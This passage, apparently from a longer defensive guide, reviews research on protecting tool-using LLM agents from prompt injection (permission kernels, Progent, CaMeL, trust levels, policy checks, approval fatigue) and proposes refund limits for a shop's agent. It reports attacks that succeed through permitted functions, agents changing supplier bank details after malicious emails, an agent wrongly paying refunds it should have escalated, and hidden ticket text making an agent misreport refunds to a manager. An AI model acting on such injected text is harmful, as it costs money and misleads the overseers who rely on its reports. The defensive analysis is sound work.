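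Alhindi tested this on 249 AgentDojo cases involving banking and workplace chat, running each three times. Restricting the agent to the functions its task required reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 7%, and the kernel refused 2,095 calls. Without an attack, task completion fell from 68% to 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model.

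Alhindi also simulated an attacker with complete control of the agent by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. The script succeeded in 248 cases with all functions available. With restricted permissions, the kernel stopped 181 of these attacks (73%), and further attempts would not have changed that. The other 67 used only permitted functions.

In the main test, about half of the successful attacks used the bank's payment function. The agent needed it to pay a bill, and the permission did not specify who could receive the money. CaMeL can do better because its policy can refuse a payment if the recipient's details came from an email. But seL4's kernel is much better verified than CaMeL's interpreter, and Alhindi suggests combining the two approaches. The published seL4 system is still a prototype and runs in a configuration that the proofs don't cover.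 Its results are also a best case, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's solution.

### Tests with adaptive attackers

Most of these results come from fixed attacks. Many defences inside the model looked strong against such attacks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the whole test three times.

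| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack targeted the part of Progent that uses a language model to update the rules. It did slightly worse than the standard attack, possibly because the changes also made it less persuasive to the agent. Progent required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues tested only one kind of adaptive attack and say that their result doesn't prove the defence is robust. They did not try an attack that used only permitted actions, which is how Alhindi's script succeeded in 67 cases.

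*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates the properties of a system that can be proved from those that can only be measured. The system gives each piece of text a trust level based on where it came from, and only sufficiently trusted text can authorise an action. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs by computer and proved that the result extends to longer ones. In adaptive tests, all 12 attempts to trigger an action failed. That alone would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 22%, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the test.

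No such proof exists for the text the model writes. The system kept hidden instructions out of its answers in 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones.

### Misused permissions and mistaken policies

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), testers asked a support agent for refunds above its limit of $500 per call. The agent never paid more than $500, but in 9 of 60 trials it paid a smaller refund when it should have passed the request to a person. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's own task instead of adding a new one. Even with CaMeL in place, at least one attack succeeded in an average of 6.2 of 90 cases per model.

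Wrong text can also do harm even if the agent takes no forbidden action. A sentence hidden in a ticket could make the agent write in the manager's weekly summary that refunds were normal when they had doubled. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this kind of harm.

Policies can be wrong too. *NOMOS* (2026) automatically turns written company policies into checks on tool calls. It initially applied one shop's rule about lists of items to two functions that don't take lists. An automatic consistency check caught this, but it would not catch a sensible-looking rule with the wrong amount. In *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, a single careless policy can undo several strict ones because an action goes ahead if any one policy allows it.

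### Approvers get tired

An operator can also require a person to approve risky actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw requests from an agent that was trying to do more than it should. Those who decided on each action as it came up approved 96 of 238 such requests (40.3%). Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who decided case by case.

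If an approver had a 40.3% chance of allowing each bad request, independently of the others, an attacker who made five requests would have about a 92% chance of at least one approval. An attentive person would probably notice the repetition, but a busy one may stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. Some users did this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue, so software should not treat them as permission to stop asking.

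The shop should therefore send its staff few requests and show them the amount, the order and any earlier refunds, not just the agent's summary.

### Three rules for the refund agent

The shop can put all of these rules in its payment software, where the model cannot change them.

| Rule | Needs a record of earlier refunds? | Most an attacker can get with q tickets |
|---|---|---|
| At most $50 per refund | No | $50 × q |
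| At most $6,000 in refunds per day | Yes | $6,000 per day, however large q is |
| Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order | No | Nothing on any other card, however large q is |

The $50 ceiling limits each loss but not the total. An attacker with a ticket that always works could take $1,000 with 20 tickets and $500,000 with 10,000. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives a similar example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Three purchases of $90 each are within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second.

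To limit total refunds per day, the shop needs a counter outside the model, as it does for the cap on tickets. The counter should include refunds that the software has approved but not yet paid, as AESP's does, so that two tickets arriving together can't both be refunded from the last $50. The shop's usual 100 refunds a day come to at most $5,000, so a limit of $6,000 would rarely affect honest customers. As with any service-wide limit, though, an attacker could use it up every day, and the shop could lose up to $180,000 over 30 days.

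The card rule needs no counter. The software takes the card number from the order record and accepts only "approve" or "refuse" from the model. Suppose a thief knows another customer's order number and wants the refund on their own card. Even if they persuade the model to approve it, the money will go to the customer who paid, no matter how many tickets the thief sends. An airline policy in *NOMOS* similarly accepts only payment methods already in the customer's profile. The card rule doesn't stop customers from lying about their own parcels, because their refunds go to the right card.

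The rule also fails if the agent can edit the order record. Alhindi tested a comparable weakness with a team of agents that paid a company's suppliers. A malicious email never caused a payment to the attacker, but in 7 of 40 runs an agent changed a supplier's bank details, so the next payment would have gone to the wrong account. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the emails with a simple program that extracted only the invoice details, and no bank details changed in another 40 runs. The shop should make the card number read-only for the agent. Customers whose cards have been closed will then need help from staff, and a thief could try to persuade the staff instead.
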